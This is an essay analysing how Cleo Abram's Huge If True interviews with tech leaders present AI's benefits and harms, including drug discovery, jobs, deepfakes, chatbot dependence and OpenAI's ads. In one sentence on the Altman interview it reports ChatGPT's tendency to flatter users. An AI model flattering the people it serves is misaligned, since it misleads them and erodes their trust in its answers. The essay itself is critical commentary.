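# How Cleo Abram's Huge If True presents the benefits and risks of AI

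## Cleo Abram, her show and her case for optimism

Cleo Abram is an American video journalist who makes *Huge If True*, a YouTube show about technologies that could greatly change the world if they work. Most episodes are explainers for viewers with no prior knowledge of the subject, on topics such as supersonic planes, quantum computers, particle colliders and artificial intelligence. On the same channel she publishes *Huge Conversations*, a series of long interviews with people building such technologies. Her guests include Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Millions of people hear the heads of AI companies discuss AI's benefits and dangers in response to questions Abram chooses.

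She studied political science at Columbia University and worked in political consulting before joining the business side of Vox, an American news site known for explanatory journalism, where she developed and sold new projects. In a Levels podcast interview, *Video content creation and maintaining journalistic integrity*, she recalls helping to sell the series *Explained* to Netflix, feeling happy for about five minutes, and then being sad that she would not get to make it. She took night classes in editing and animation and made videos for Vox in her spare time. When Vox invited pitches for the second season of *Explained*, she submitted four. Netflix approved one, and Vox made her a producer. She later hosted *Glad You Asked*, a Vox series for YouTube that earned an Emmy nomination in 2020.

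Abram left in January 2022 to start her own channel. It had nearly 6 million subscribers when she gave an interview to Semafor's media podcast *Mixed Signals* in June 2025, and more than 8.1 million by June 2026. It passed 9 million later that year.

Her AI coverage uses a few technical terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence means an AI that is far better than people at almost all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

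### The argument

Abram makes her case most fully in *Cleo Abram* (2026), a two-hour conversation with Trevor Noah and his co-host, Eugene, on the podcast *What Now? with Trevor Noah*. She argues that people who can picture a better future are more likely to help build it, and that the news shows them too few such futures. By her reasoning, a show that explains plausible benefits in a way newcomers can follow does some public good.

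While covering technology at Vox, Abram grew unhappy with her own media diet, especially what she calls its knee-jerk pessimism. Then, searching the *New York Times* archive, she came across an article of October 9, 1903, headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". It argued from the slow evolution of birds that human flight was millions of years away, and suggested that people could put their effort to better use. The Wright brothers flew on December 17 of that year. Abram thinks people still have the same reflex, saying that a new technology won't work and then, once it starts to, that nobody will want it or that it can only do harm.

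She thinks this does two kinds of damage. First, pessimism ends the conversation too early. People who assume planes cannot fly run out of things to say in about five minutes, while people who assume they can will go on to discuss families living far apart, changes in global trade, carbon dioxide and mass tourism. She holds that people only get to the real problems of a technology once they suppose that it succeeds. Second, pessimism makes people feel helpless. Someone who hears only that quantum computers threaten security, and never that they might help find new medicines, has little reason to try to improve anything and may as well look after themselves.

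The flying-machine story is memorable but weak evidence for Abram's argument. It is a single article, which people remember because it turned out to be so wrong, and nobody collects the skeptical articles about inventions that did fail. The Wrights also flew despite the newspaper's skepticism, whereas Abram needs cases in which pessimism kept somebody from trying. One of Noah's hosts raised a related difficulty, that a little pessimism may spur people on, since successful people often talk about the teacher who told them they would never amount to anything. The answer in the studio was that such people needed some optimism to push back with, and that the same remark must have defeated many others. That seems right to me as a guess about human nature, but more anecdotes won't settle it, because the stories of the people who were defeated never get told.

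An experiment could test Abram's premise by showing some viewers a hopeful explainer and others an alarming one, with the same facts in both, and checking months later who had taken a course, changed jobs or written to a legislator. Abram cites no such evidence to Noah, and the growth of her channel is not a substitute, since subscriber counts measure what people like to watch. In her interview with Huang, which Sozai's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang’s Vision for the Future* transcribes, she also describes her viewers as optimists who already want to build better futures, so one who later becomes an engineer may have been heading there anyway. Her premise is most believable for another viewer she describes to Huang, the 12-year-old who is only starting to learn.

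The claim about the news is easier to accept, though her own success complicates it. Noah suggested that videos about how the Large Hadron Collider or an asteroid is going to kill everyone might do slightly better than the ones she makes now, and she allowed that they might in the very short term. Yet her cheerful videos have drawn an enormous audience, and she told Levels that many people seemed to have felt the same lack she did. This supports her view that there was a gap to fill, but it also suggests that the hunt for clicks does not fully explain the gap, because optimism evidently gets clicks too. Journalism may also be only part of the cause of the public's fear of AI. Noah attributed much of that fear to films such as *The Terminator*, and if he is right, better news coverage would address only some of it.

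AI also fits the argument less well than aircraft do. The 1903 article expressed doubt that the machine would work, whereas many people who worry about AI fear for their jobs or for human control because they assume it will work. Abram's method of supposing success leads to those fears, just as it led from planes to carbon dioxide. She does say that optimism includes thinking through failure.

Abram also believes the public benefits when more people understand a complicated technology early, because more of them will help it go right. Noah offered an example from a Microsoft event in Washington State, where the company was launching a program to bring AI into schools with teachers advising on it. A student journalist asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether the advisory panel included any students. Smith said he hadn't thought of that, and agreed on the spot that it should. Early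 involvement changed the plan, but it did so through a pointed question about an omission, put directly to the man in charge. An explainer that leaves its viewers excited but no better able to ask that sort of question would do much less good than Abram hopes.

### What gets onto the show

Abram has turned the mission into three tests for a video idea. It must make a good explainer, be genuinely optimistic and be visually striking. An earlier interview on YouTube's blog, *5 huge if true moments for Cleo Abram*, included a fourth test, that the technology or discovery should matter a good deal in the future. She told Noah that the tests counterbalance the pressures on journalists to be gloomy or sensational, and that her team and audience can now tell when something doesn't feel like the show.

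Most of the work goes into explaining. Abram told Levels that her routine before editing is to read perhaps eight books, interview three experts on background and one on the record, and often film on location. She sees her role as asking what the viewer would ask and translating the answers, and she does not present herself as an expert. When she gets a fact wrong, she posts a correction tied to that moment in the video. Her examples are a mistaken conversion from metric units and a cave she placed in the wrong country. She says no major story has yet been wrong in its underlying point.

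The test of optimism differs from the others because it concerns the conclusion. Her episode on voting by phone shows how it works. She started out thinking that if people can bank online, they ought to be able to vote online, and she talked both to people building mobile voting and to people who deeply oppose it. The encryption experts explained that banks accept some fraud because convenience brings in more business, while an election cannot accept any. They also pointed out that the attackers would include foreign governments. Such an attacker would not need to change any votes. Rain is already known to lower turnout slightly, and a hacker could have the same effect in a few chosen districts with slow screens and failed logins, and nobody would notice the attack. The episode still ends by saying that the effort is worth making, and introduces the people working on it.

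That ending is fair, and it helps show what Abram means by optimism. Optimism can be a forecast that things will probably go well, a way of choosing subjects, or a motive for doing something. Abram openly claims the last two but is more careful about forecasts. The show's name is conditional, and the voting episode told viewers that the problem was much harder than they thought. She sometimes makes predictions, as when she told Noah that she was very optimistic about where independent media is going, but her case doesn't depend on them.

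If a story has to end hopefully to get onto the show, the hopeful endings are weak evidence of how often technologies turn out well. Viewers can easily miss this and conclude after fifty episodes that most hard problems are on their way to a solution. That mistake matters more with AI than with curling stones, the subject of one of Abram's Olympic videos, because people disagree about whether AI will turn out well.

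### The interviews

*Huge Conversations* has the same mission as the show's ordinary episodes. But while an ordinary episode can set one expert's view against another's, an interview relies on a single guest, who usually runs the company that stands to gain.

Abram makes up for some of this with preparation. She told Huang that she had prepared for several months and had held background conversations with many members of his team; her introduction to the video mentions dozens of background interviews in all. She told him she wanted the two of them to make a "joint explainer" about using technology to improve the future, for an audience that might include an expert in another field who doesn't know one kind of chip from another. She would ask how computing had reached this point, what was happening now and what Huang saw coming next, but not about his management style, regulation or politics.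 She said those topics were important but that her audience could find them well covered elsewhere.

Abram gave Altman a similar speech in August 2025. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), she ruled out questions about valuation, the competition for AI talent and fundraising, again because others cover them well. Instead she proposed to "time travel" with him to different moments in the future he is trying to build. She also read out, word for word, questions she had collected from other technology leaders, including Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Huang.

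This approach has several advantages. Discussing company finances would take up time and teach a beginner little about AI. Abram also tells viewers on camera what she will leave out, which many interviewers never do. And a guest who doesn't expect a hostile interview may explain things better.

Regulation is different because most of her viewers will never design a chip or train a model. They can help a technology go right largely as voters, customers, employees and parents, and the rules that govern AI companies are one of the main things they can influence. An interview that sets those rules aside leaves out much of the participation her argument calls for. (She did not put regulation on the list for Altman.) Her reason for setting the rules aside is also in some tension with her description of the audience, because people with no prior knowledge are the least likely to have read the coverage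 elsewhere.

Another problem with a "joint explainer" is that it makes Huang a co-author, which gives his predictions the same standing as his technical explanations. He is an excellent source on how a graphics processor works, but he has a stake in how people imagine a world full of Nvidia's processors. Background conversations with his staff would help Abram understand his view, but they are a poor way to find its flaws. Taking questions for Altman from Huang and Collison broadens the range of perspectives only slightly, since both are also chief executives.

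### Access, money and independence

Critics have made this objection forcefully about technology journalism in general. In The Nation's *The Problem With “CEO Said a Thing” Journalism* (2026), the podcast host Paris Marx and the journalist Karl Bode discuss how technology reporters, together with corporate interests, irresponsibly raise the profile of technology executives and damage public trust in journalism. The episode's description does not mention Abram. There is little published criticism of her by name and she has seldom replied to critics directly, so her answer has to be inferred from what she says about the series and about working for herself.

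Abram wrote to her subscribers that she wants to use the series to find out how the leading builders of new technology picture the future, "so you can decide for yourself what you think of it". This is a reasonable defense of letting powerful people talk at length, because their plans will affect everyone and it is useful to have them on record in plain language. But viewers also need something to compare those plans with, and the format provides little unless Abram's questions supply it.

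Abram told Noah that she did not want the incentives, constraints and lack of control that come with a big media company. She never pitched the show to one, and nobody above her can order a scarier headline or kill a story. Noah was torn, because when the BBC gets something wrong, he said, people know where to find the BBC, whereas a YouTube channel is harder to hold to account. Abram agreed that people who now run shows bigger than many media companies have to work out how to take responsibility for what they publish, but she did not say how, beyond her corrections policy.

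Although Abram has no employer, she still depends on guests and sponsors. A show built around famous founders needs them to keep agreeing to interviews, and a reputation for being friendly to guests presumably helps. No evidence shows that Abram has softened a question for this reason, and any interviewer in her position would have the same incentive.

Abram's documented commercial ties are ordinary for a YouTube channel of this size. Her channel description, which RSS Parrot's *Cleo Abram* reproduces, invites companies to sponsor episodes. In 2025 the electric racing series Formula E sponsored her to make documentaries about the science behind the competition. That December she signed with the talent agency UTA. In *YouTube Creator Cleo Abram Signs With UTA For Representation*, Adler reported that the agency would work on brand partnerships, new content, events and consumer products for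 her, and that NBCUniversal and YouTube were sending her to cover the 2026 Winter Olympics. None of these reports describes a payment from Nvidia or OpenAI.

Google's connection to the show is more complicated because it owns both YouTube and Google DeepMind, the laboratory that Hassabis runs. YouTube distributes her show, splits advertising revenue with its creators and has promoted her on its official blog. Nothing suggests that Google had a say in her questions to Hassabis, but viewers ought to know before watching that she is interviewing an executive of the company that distributes her work.

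## How the episodes present AI's benefits

Abram told YouTube's blog that every episode would explain how a technology works and how it might play out. In her AI interviews, she starts with something that has already happened, explains the mechanism behind it, and then asks her guest how far the same mechanism could go. Viewers can check the past events against the record, but for the predictions they mostly have to rely on a guest who is selling the technology.

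### From video games to robots

The January 2025 interview with Huang starts with video games in the 1990s, when realistic graphics needed more arithmetic than home computers could manage. An ordinary processor, or CPU, carries out its instructions largely one after another. According to Sozai's transcript, Nvidia's founders had noticed that about 10 percent of a program's code does 99 percent of the processing, and that this part can run in parallel, as many small calculations at once. So they built a second chip, the graphics processor or GPU, to run that part. If that 99 percent of the processing took no time, the program would run 100 times faster. Abram illustrates the difference between the chips with an old Nvidia video in which the presenters of *MythBusters* use a small robot that fires paintballs one by one, then a huge one that fires them all together.

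Games also funded the research. Then scientists started using the chips. A quantum chemist told Huang that he could now do his life's work in his lifetime, although he had to set up his molecules as a graphics problem for the GPU to process them. Nvidia built CUDA, a platform for programming GPUs, to make this kind of work easier.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on Nvidia's gaming cards, in a photo-labeling contest. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. AlexNet had learned from examples instead of following step-by-step directions, as older software did. Huang says Nvidia asked how far the method could go, redesigned its computers accordingly, and invested tens of billions of dollars before seeing a return.

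This history is clear but reflects Nvidia's perspective. AlexNet also depended on training methods from the 1980s and on more than a million labeled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's team had spent years assembling. A newcomer could easily finish the interview thinking that the chips alone were responsible for AlexNet's success.

Huang then extends the argument to robots, asking why a network that can turn text into images can't also turn words into movements. Robots need practice, but physical ones learn slowly and wear out. Nvidia's solution combines Omniverse, which simulates a space using the known laws of physics, with Cosmos, a model that generates many plausible versions of a scene. Abram gives the example of a factory robot that has to learn every route through a building. In simulation, it can try them all in a fraction of the time, including in the dark or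 with the way blocked. Huang concludes that "everything that moves will be robotic someday", and that this will happen soon.

His remark that the physical world will then be "exactly the same" for the robot is the weak point, because a skill that works in simulation can fail on a real floor with real friction. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. Abram doesn't ask how big the gap is or what "soon" means.

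She also leaves a doubtful number unchallenged. Huang shows her a mock-up of a $3,000 desktop AI computer and says that the $250,000 machine he delivered to OpenAI in 2016 needed 10,000 times more power. The 2016 machine drew up to about 3,200 watts, so the new one would have to run on about a third of a watt, less than a phone charger supplies. Huang may have meant another comparison, but he doesn't give one.

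Abram also looks at a humanoid robot in *I Challenged Boston Dynamics' Famous Atlas Robot*. Her reading list for viewers includes Boston Dynamics' statement that general-purpose robots should not carry weapons.

### AlphaFold and the missing drug

Abram makes her best case for a benefit of AI in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, her April 2026 interview with Hassabis. She had the names of DeepMind's projects put on Jenga blocks, and the first one they pull out is AlphaFold, for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize.

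Proteins carry out most of the functions in living things. Each one starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the chain from DNA quickly and cheaply, but to find the shape they had to crystallize the protein and shoot X-rays at it, which Abram says could take years and hundreds of thousands of dollars per protein. They had wanted to predict the shape from the chain alone for 50 years, and AlphaFold does this in seconds.

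A protein's shape matters for medicine because many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking or strengthening its effect. Once chemists know the shape, they can look for the right place on the protein's surface and design a compound to fit. In the process Hassabis describes, software then predicts how strongly the compound will bind and checks it against the other 20,000 or so human proteins, since binding to the wrong one causes side effects. The designers adjust the compound and repeat these steps, and only the final candidates go to a laboratory for testing.

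Abram also has Hassabis retell a 2021 meeting that a film crew happened to record. His team was planning the traditional service, in which scientists send in a protein and get a structure back. Hassabis used his phone to calculate how long it would take to predict the structure of every protein known to science. At ten seconds each, the roughly 200 million proteins would take two billion seconds, or about 63 years on one machine, so about 63 machines could finish in a year. Even if each protein took ten times as long, 630 machines would be enough, and Google has far more than that. Hassabis realized that predicting every structure and putting the results online for free would probably be less work than building the service.

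The explanation is very good because a viewer can redo that sum and see why it led to the decision. The free database also helps people with little money. Hassabis mentions researchers working on wheat and nonprofits working on malaria, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, which drug companies neglect because the patients are poor.

Abram then presses for proof, saying that one of the hardest things in her research was finding a case in which AlphaFold had sped up the development of "a drug that I could now take". Hassabis answers that more than 3 million scientists use AlphaFold, and that someone at a drug company told him almost every future drug will probably have involved it. But he says most of the work is still at the stage of understanding diseases. He adds that some drugs are in clinical trials, "as I understand it", though he doesn't name any, and he hopes to see dozens in a few years.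 His favorite result so far is the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring of proteins that controls what enters and leaves the cell nucleus. Teams worked it out by combining AlphaFold with experimental data. When Abram suggests that this might lead to treatments, he says it potentially could, but that it was more for fundamental biology.

That answer is candid, and the lack of a drug by April 2026 is only weak evidence against AlphaFold. Hassabis says a drug takes ten years on average, so a project that began with the first public predictions in 2021 would finish around 2031. But the drug company scientist's remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chemists will look up a structure if it's free, and a drug can "use" AlphaFold in that sense without being developed any faster.

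Better evidence may come from Isomorphic Labs, the company Hassabis spun out to design drugs with these tools. It has 18 or 19 drug programs, including some for heart disease, cancer and immune disorders, though he doesn't tell Abram that any has reached trials. He says only about 10 percent of drugs get through all the clinical stages. If all 19 entered trials and succeeded at that rate, about two would become medicines. Five or six would be a real sign that AI designs better drugs.

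Abram qualifies this claim with a warning from John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, that protein structure is one part of a larger problem. She also reads out a question about AlphaGenome, a DeepMind system that predicts whether a change to a single letter of DNA is likely to cause disease. The question comes from Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the gene-editing method CRISPR, who asks how soon AI will reliably find the exact change behind a patient's illness so that CRISPR can fix it. Hassabis says AlphaGenome is the best system of its kind but probably not good enough yet, and that diseases involving several mutations are harder still.

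### Move 37

The other half of the Hassabis interview is about creativity. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and won 4–1. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line of the board. Hassabis says a Go master would slap a student's wrist for playing there, but the stone proved decisive much later in the game. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, there was about a one in 10,000 chance that a person would have chosen that move.

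Abram asks Hassabis what future he saw at that moment, and he explains why Go had been so hard. The game has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, too many to search by brute force, and its masters often say only that a move felt right, which gives programmers no rule to write down. AlphaGo learned typical moves from human games and then searched beyond them. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules. It played 100,000 random games against itself, and DeepMind trained a slightly better version on the results, which produced better games for training the next version. After 16 or 17 rounds, it could beat the world champion. Hassabis once watched AlphaZero learn chess over a single day, and by lunchtime he could only just compete with it.

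Abram infers that a system able to do this in Go might also find surprising solutions in fusion, quantum computing or chip design. Part of that has held up. She names AlphaTensor, which found new ways to multiply matrices, the central operation in neural networks. Hassabis points out that making this multiplication even 5 percent faster would save a great deal on training runs that cost tens of billions of dollars.

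But Abram groups games and algorithms with physics without mentioning that their rules are known exactly and that a computer can check almost effortlessly whether an attempt succeeded. AlphaZero could play 100,000 bad games as it learned, but nobody can run that many bad clinical trials. Move 37 is therefore much better evidence of what AI can do in mathematics and software than of what it can do in medicine.

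### Altman's bet

In an August 2025 interview, Abram read Altman a question from Patrick Collison of Stripe about when a large language model would make a significant scientific discovery. Collison excluded mathematics and specialized systems such as AlphaFold, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Altman bet that by late 2027 most people would agree that AI had driven a significant discovery.

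He thought the models only needed more cognitive power. They had gone from problems that take a mathematician seconds or minutes to competition problems that take about an hour and a half, and an important new theorem might take a thousand hours. Progress then came quickly. In July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* discussed how the general-purpose model Fable had helped refute a famous conjecture in algebra. By December, the LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

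These results show that AI can make important discoveries, and they support Altman's view that the models would get to thousand-hour problems. They don't win him the bet on Collison's terms, which excluded mathematics. Altman left out that exclusion when he restated the bet, and under his looser wording he already has a strong case, a year early. Under the strict wording, he still needs a general-purpose model to produce a result in biology, chemistry or physics that most people accept as significant. Neither man said how they would determine whether most people accept it.

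To explore how mathematics differs from the other sciences, Abram asked Altman when a model that had all of physics up to 1899 would come up with general relativity. Altman replied that thinking harder about existing data might bring some progress, but that big advances would probably need new instruments and experiments, which take time.

Altman's forecast for medicine faces the same delay. He expects AI to help cure, "or at least treat", a significant number of diseases by 2035. When Abram asked for specifics, he described a future model, GPT-8, working on one particular cancer. It would read the literature and give a technician nine experiments to run. Two months later, when the cells had grown, it would study the results, request another experiment and propose a molecule, which would go to mice, then to people, then to the regulator. This example is more useful to a viewer than a promise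 to revolutionize healthcare, because it shows which steps AI could shorten and which would still require waiting. The forecast itself is so vague that it could hardly fail, because doctors already treat more diseases each decade and Altman gave no number that would separate AI's contribution from ordinary progress.

### Distant futures and lonely people

Near the end of the interview with Hassabis, Abram asks him to describe the plot of a science-fiction film in which he succeeds. He picks something like Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. Within about 50 years, he says, people could have built AGI safely and used it to solve what he calls "root node problems", whose solutions open up whole branches of research, as AlphaFold did. Fusion or better superconductors and batteries would make clean energy practically free. People would live longer without terrible diseases, mine asteroids and carry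 consciousness to the rest of the galaxy.

"I believe you when you're saying these things," Abram replies. She could have questioned Hassabis's claim that free energy would open up space because fuel is still the main cost of space travel. Propellant is a very small part of the price of a launch, and most of the money goes on the rocket and the people who build and operate it. The future he describes also depends on AGI, but the strongest evidence in the interview is AlphaFold, which does one job and has no general intelligence. Hassabis makes a similar distinction when he says he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer and built more tools like AlphaFold in the meantime.

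Abram was more persistent with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whose interview, *Meta's Vision for AR Glasses and the Future of Human Connection*, opened the Huge Conversations series in September 2024. He shows her glasses that project holograms into the room, and predicts that they will make people feel physically together. The glasses would also let a personal AI see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. Abram loves the idea of playing Scrabble with her mother at a distance but says she would still miss hugging her, and Zuckerberg concedes that touch is hard.

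According to Voicenotes' *Presence, Social Connection, and AI's Impact on Human Development*, Abram then cites data showing that American adults spend nearly 30 percent less time socializing in person than they did 20 years ago. For people aged 15 to 24, the drop is nearly 70 percent. The share of Americans without a single close friend has risen from 3 to 12 percent in 30 years. She asks why people are struggling to connect when they have so many tools for it. Zuckerberg says that the trends began before most of the technology, and that people want perhaps ten friends but have two or three. He says glasses would give him more time with his sister, who lives across the country, without reducing his time with his wife.

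His answer is plausible for the sister, but it explains the figures less convincingly. A trend can start before social media and still get worse because of it, and the 20 years in question are roughly the lifetime of Facebook. The figures don't prove that social media made the trend worse either, because the number for young people ends in 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people apart. Abram doesn't challenge him and moves on to a question about skills.

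Abram says some technologies, such as live translation, remove a struggle that nobody needs. In other cases, she says, the struggle is the point, as when children learn to put their feelings into words, which Zuckerberg had suggested AI could help with. Zuckerberg doesn't really draw a line between the two. He tells her that people will always find new things to struggle with, though he thinks children should probably still learn to program because it teaches them to think rigorously, just as mental arithmetic is still worth learning when everyone has a calculator.

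## How she asks about jobs, dependence and other harms to society

In August 2025, Abram asked Altman a sharper version of a question she had asked Zuckerberg eleven months earlier, when he told her that mental arithmetic was still worth learning. The Altman interview also covers generated video, jobs, OpenAI's commercial temptations and ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users. Altman often answered first with a story about what an ambitious person could do with the technology, and he usually gave a fuller answer when Abram asked again.

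### Thinking with a chatbot

Altman raised the subject himself. At school he had programmed the game Snake on a graphing calculator, which was slow and painful. An early copy of GPT-5, which OpenAI was launching that week, wrote the game in seven seconds. He wondered for about three seconds whether children would miss something by skipping the struggle. Then he started asking for new features, watched the game change as he typed, and decided he was thrilled for the children.

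Abram answered with an idea from weightlifting called "time under tension", which holds that you gain much more from squatting 100 pounds in 30 seconds than in three. She said that her own best work had taken a lot of sitting and struggling, and that some people might be using chatbots to escape from thinking. According to a second transcript, by Versolexis, she also noted the irony that building the tools had taken an enormous amount of this kind of effort. She anticipated the usual reply, that people handed arithmetic to calculators and moved on to harder problems, and asked whether this time was different.

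Altman said it was. He said some people clearly use ChatGPT to avoid thinking, while others think more than ever with it. He hoped OpenAI could design it to get more people to think harder, and said he took inspiration from the most engaged 5 percent of users. He also guessed that people would keep working hard because expectations rise as tools improve, and Abram didn't follow up on his answer.

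This answer doesn't resolve the worry. The top 5 percent would probably push themselves with any tool, and rising expectations can make people produce more without making them think more. Altman's story about improving Snake in seconds doesn't resolve it either, because he had already learned to program the slow way. Abram's comparison to lifting suggests a better test. Lifters measure their progress by what they can lift afterward, so researchers could have one group learn with a chatbot and another without, then give both a problem to solve unaided.

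A year later, OpenAI built something like what Altman had hoped for, but for teenagers. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes the version for 13- to 17-year-olds that OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. It guides students toward a solution instead of supplying one, and a teenager or parent can choose hours when this study mode is on by default. Elgan considers the launch an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. That seems too harsh for study help, because an adult who wants a quick answer may have good reasons. But on October 7, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had found that the teen version's guardrails weren't working as promised.

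### What a teenager will take for real

Abram's example of generated media was a video of rabbits jumping on a trampoline. It looked like footage from somebody's backyard, and many people enjoyed it before they found out that AI had made it. She asked Altman how the two of them would know what was real if they were teenagers scrolling online in 2030.

Altman mentioned cryptographic signatures, which let a person or organization vouch for a file in a way that exposes any later change. But he expected people's standards to shift instead. An iPhone already does a lot of processing between the light hitting the sensor and the picture on the screen. A beautiful vacation photo leaves out the line of tourists waiting to take the same one. People accept all this, he said, and the threshold for what they consider real will keep moving. Abram suggested that this made it a question of education, and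 he replied that media has always been a little bit real and a little bit not. (Versolexis gives her remark to Altman, but its transcript is condensed and runs several of her lines into his.)

This conflates how much software has altered a picture with whether the event in it took place. People can accept a phone sharpening a photo of the moon and still need to know whether a candidate shown taking a bribe in a video really took it. Altman could easily pass over the difference because the example was rabbits jumping, and it matters very little whether they really did.

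Hassabis gave Abram a more practical answer in April 2026, when she asked which AI worries get too much attention and which get too little. In Cockatoo's transcript, he describes SynthID, which watermarks the images and video that Google's models generate so software can identify them later. Google introduced it in 2023, according to Fast Company Middle East. Hassabis thinks every generative AI company should build in something similar. He then called the problem small compared with the risks of AGI, and Abram moved on to what AI will never be able to do.

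A watermark helps only when the maker of the model cooperates. A video without one may be genuine or may come from a model that doesn't add watermarks. Signatures can show where a signed video came from, but they don't help identify the source of unsigned ones. As Fast Company Middle East points out, people may also start to suspect that genuine footage is fake, and watermarking the fakes does little to show that the footage is real. Abram's teenager would need both systems and an app that displayed the results while she scrolled, but Abram didn't ask either man who would make the apps do that.

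OpenAI later shut down its video app, Sora, in March 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). That removes one source of such videos, but Altman's forecast was about what viewers will tolerate by 2030.

### The graduate and the 62-year-old

To ask about jobs, Abram first had Altman imagine that they were both graduating from college in 2035. She cited a prediction by some AI leaders that AI would replace half of the entry-level white-collar workforce within five years. Before he could respond, she added that her own job would have been unthinkable a decade earlier and asked what new kinds of work might be coming. Altman answered the hopeful part of the question, saying that the 2035 graduate might be leaving to explore the solar system in a very well-paid job and feeling sorry for people who had to do the boring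 old kind of work.

Abram brought him back to 2030 and the prediction. He agreed that some classes of jobs would disappear, but said that young people adapt best. He was more worried about the 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain. He said that if he were 22 and graduating now, he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history". She asked why, and he said that one person could probably now start a company that would be worth more than a billion dollars. In 2026, Hassabis similarly told her that a kid could probably start a multibillion-dollar business by using AI tools in a new way.

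Both men may be right about that, but they told most graduates very little. Few people found a company of that size, whatever tools they have, and a billion-dollar company with one employee offers no entry-level jobs. Young people's ability to adapt also depends partly on those jobs, because many of them learn a profession there. Abram could have asked what happens to a good but unexceptional graduate who wants to be an accountant.

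The prediction she quoted is for 2030, so December 2026 is too early to judge it. The figures to watch are hiring rates for people in their early twenties and for older workers in the same occupations, where AI can do much of the work. If employers hire fewer people from both groups, a weak economy might explain it, but a fall only among the younger workers would be harder to reconcile with Altman's optimism.

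Later in the interview, Abram said she had heard AI leaders say the coming change would be like the Industrial Revolution, but ten times bigger and ten times faster. (Hassabis used this comparison for AGI in a talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June.) She said the Industrial Revolution brought modern medicine, sanitation and mass production, but was also incredibly difficult for a lot of people for about 100 years. She asked, if everything goes the way Altman hopes, "who still gets hurt in the meantime?"

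If a change were literally ten times as big and took a tenth of the time, it would happen a hundred times as fast, and the hardship would last a decade instead of a century. A decade could still take up the rest of a 55-year-old's working life.

Altman said he didn't know what living through the change would feel like. He trusted people to adapt and find new things to do, and he thought society's inertia would slow the change, but he admitted that nobody knows how fast it could go. He didn't say which groups would be hurt, and neither he nor Abram returned to his earlier example, the 62-year-old.

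Abram did ask Altman what the public could do ahead of time to reduce the harm from AI. She said the first industrial revolution had made public health so bad that it led to modern sanitation, and the second had made working conditions so bad that it led to protections for workers. Altman, stressing that he was speculating, said the social contract might have to change, and that society would probably need to decide how to share access to AI computing power. The best course he could see was to make it as cheap and abundant as possible, because otherwise he could imagine wars over it.

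That is a real proposal, but an odd match for her examples. Governments built sewers and limited working hours, sometimes against the wishes of the companies involved, whereas OpenAI needs cheap computing to grow. Cheap computing also doesn't provide anyone with an income. A laid-off bookkeeper with unlimited access to AI would still have to find a use for it that somebody would pay for, when everyone else had the same access. Abram didn't raise this, but her question led to the only policy idea in the interview.

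### Winning and restraint

Abram told Altman that there is a big difference between winning the AI race and building the future that would be best for most people. She asked for an example of a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He said there were a lot, and talked about trust. He said ChatGPT isn't meant to get people to use it all day or buy something, and that OpenAI passes up things that would bring faster growth or more time in the app. Abram asked for specifics. "Well, we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet," he said. When she said that an avatar like that would probably increase the time people spent in the app, he agreed, and she changed the subject.

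His example of a sacrifice was weak even then, because a sexbot could easily have hurt OpenAI's reputation more than the revenue was worth. This would have been a good place to press him, perhaps by asking which feature OpenAI had dropped even though it raised usage in testing. Near the end of the interview, Altman himself imagined an AI device that would listen in and tell her afterward that he hadn't given a good answer and she should "really drill him on that".

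Altman's example of restraint also became less convincing in October 2025, two months after the interview, when he announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations. An adult mode isn't quite a sexbot avatar, so what he had said remained literally true. OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, The Next Web reported. The company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The feature still had no launch date on September 6, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

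Advertising is the more important test, because Altman had said ChatGPT wasn't trying to sell people anything. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), dated January 16, OpenAI said it planned to put labeled ads below answers for adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier. It promised that ads would not influence the answers and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers or optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

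OpenAI began testing the ads in the United States on February 9. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) found them harmless enough, but compared them to Google's first ads 25 years earlier and expected a far more sophisticated system within a few years. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by August 31 the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. On October 5, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), the company introduced a more visual format and put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

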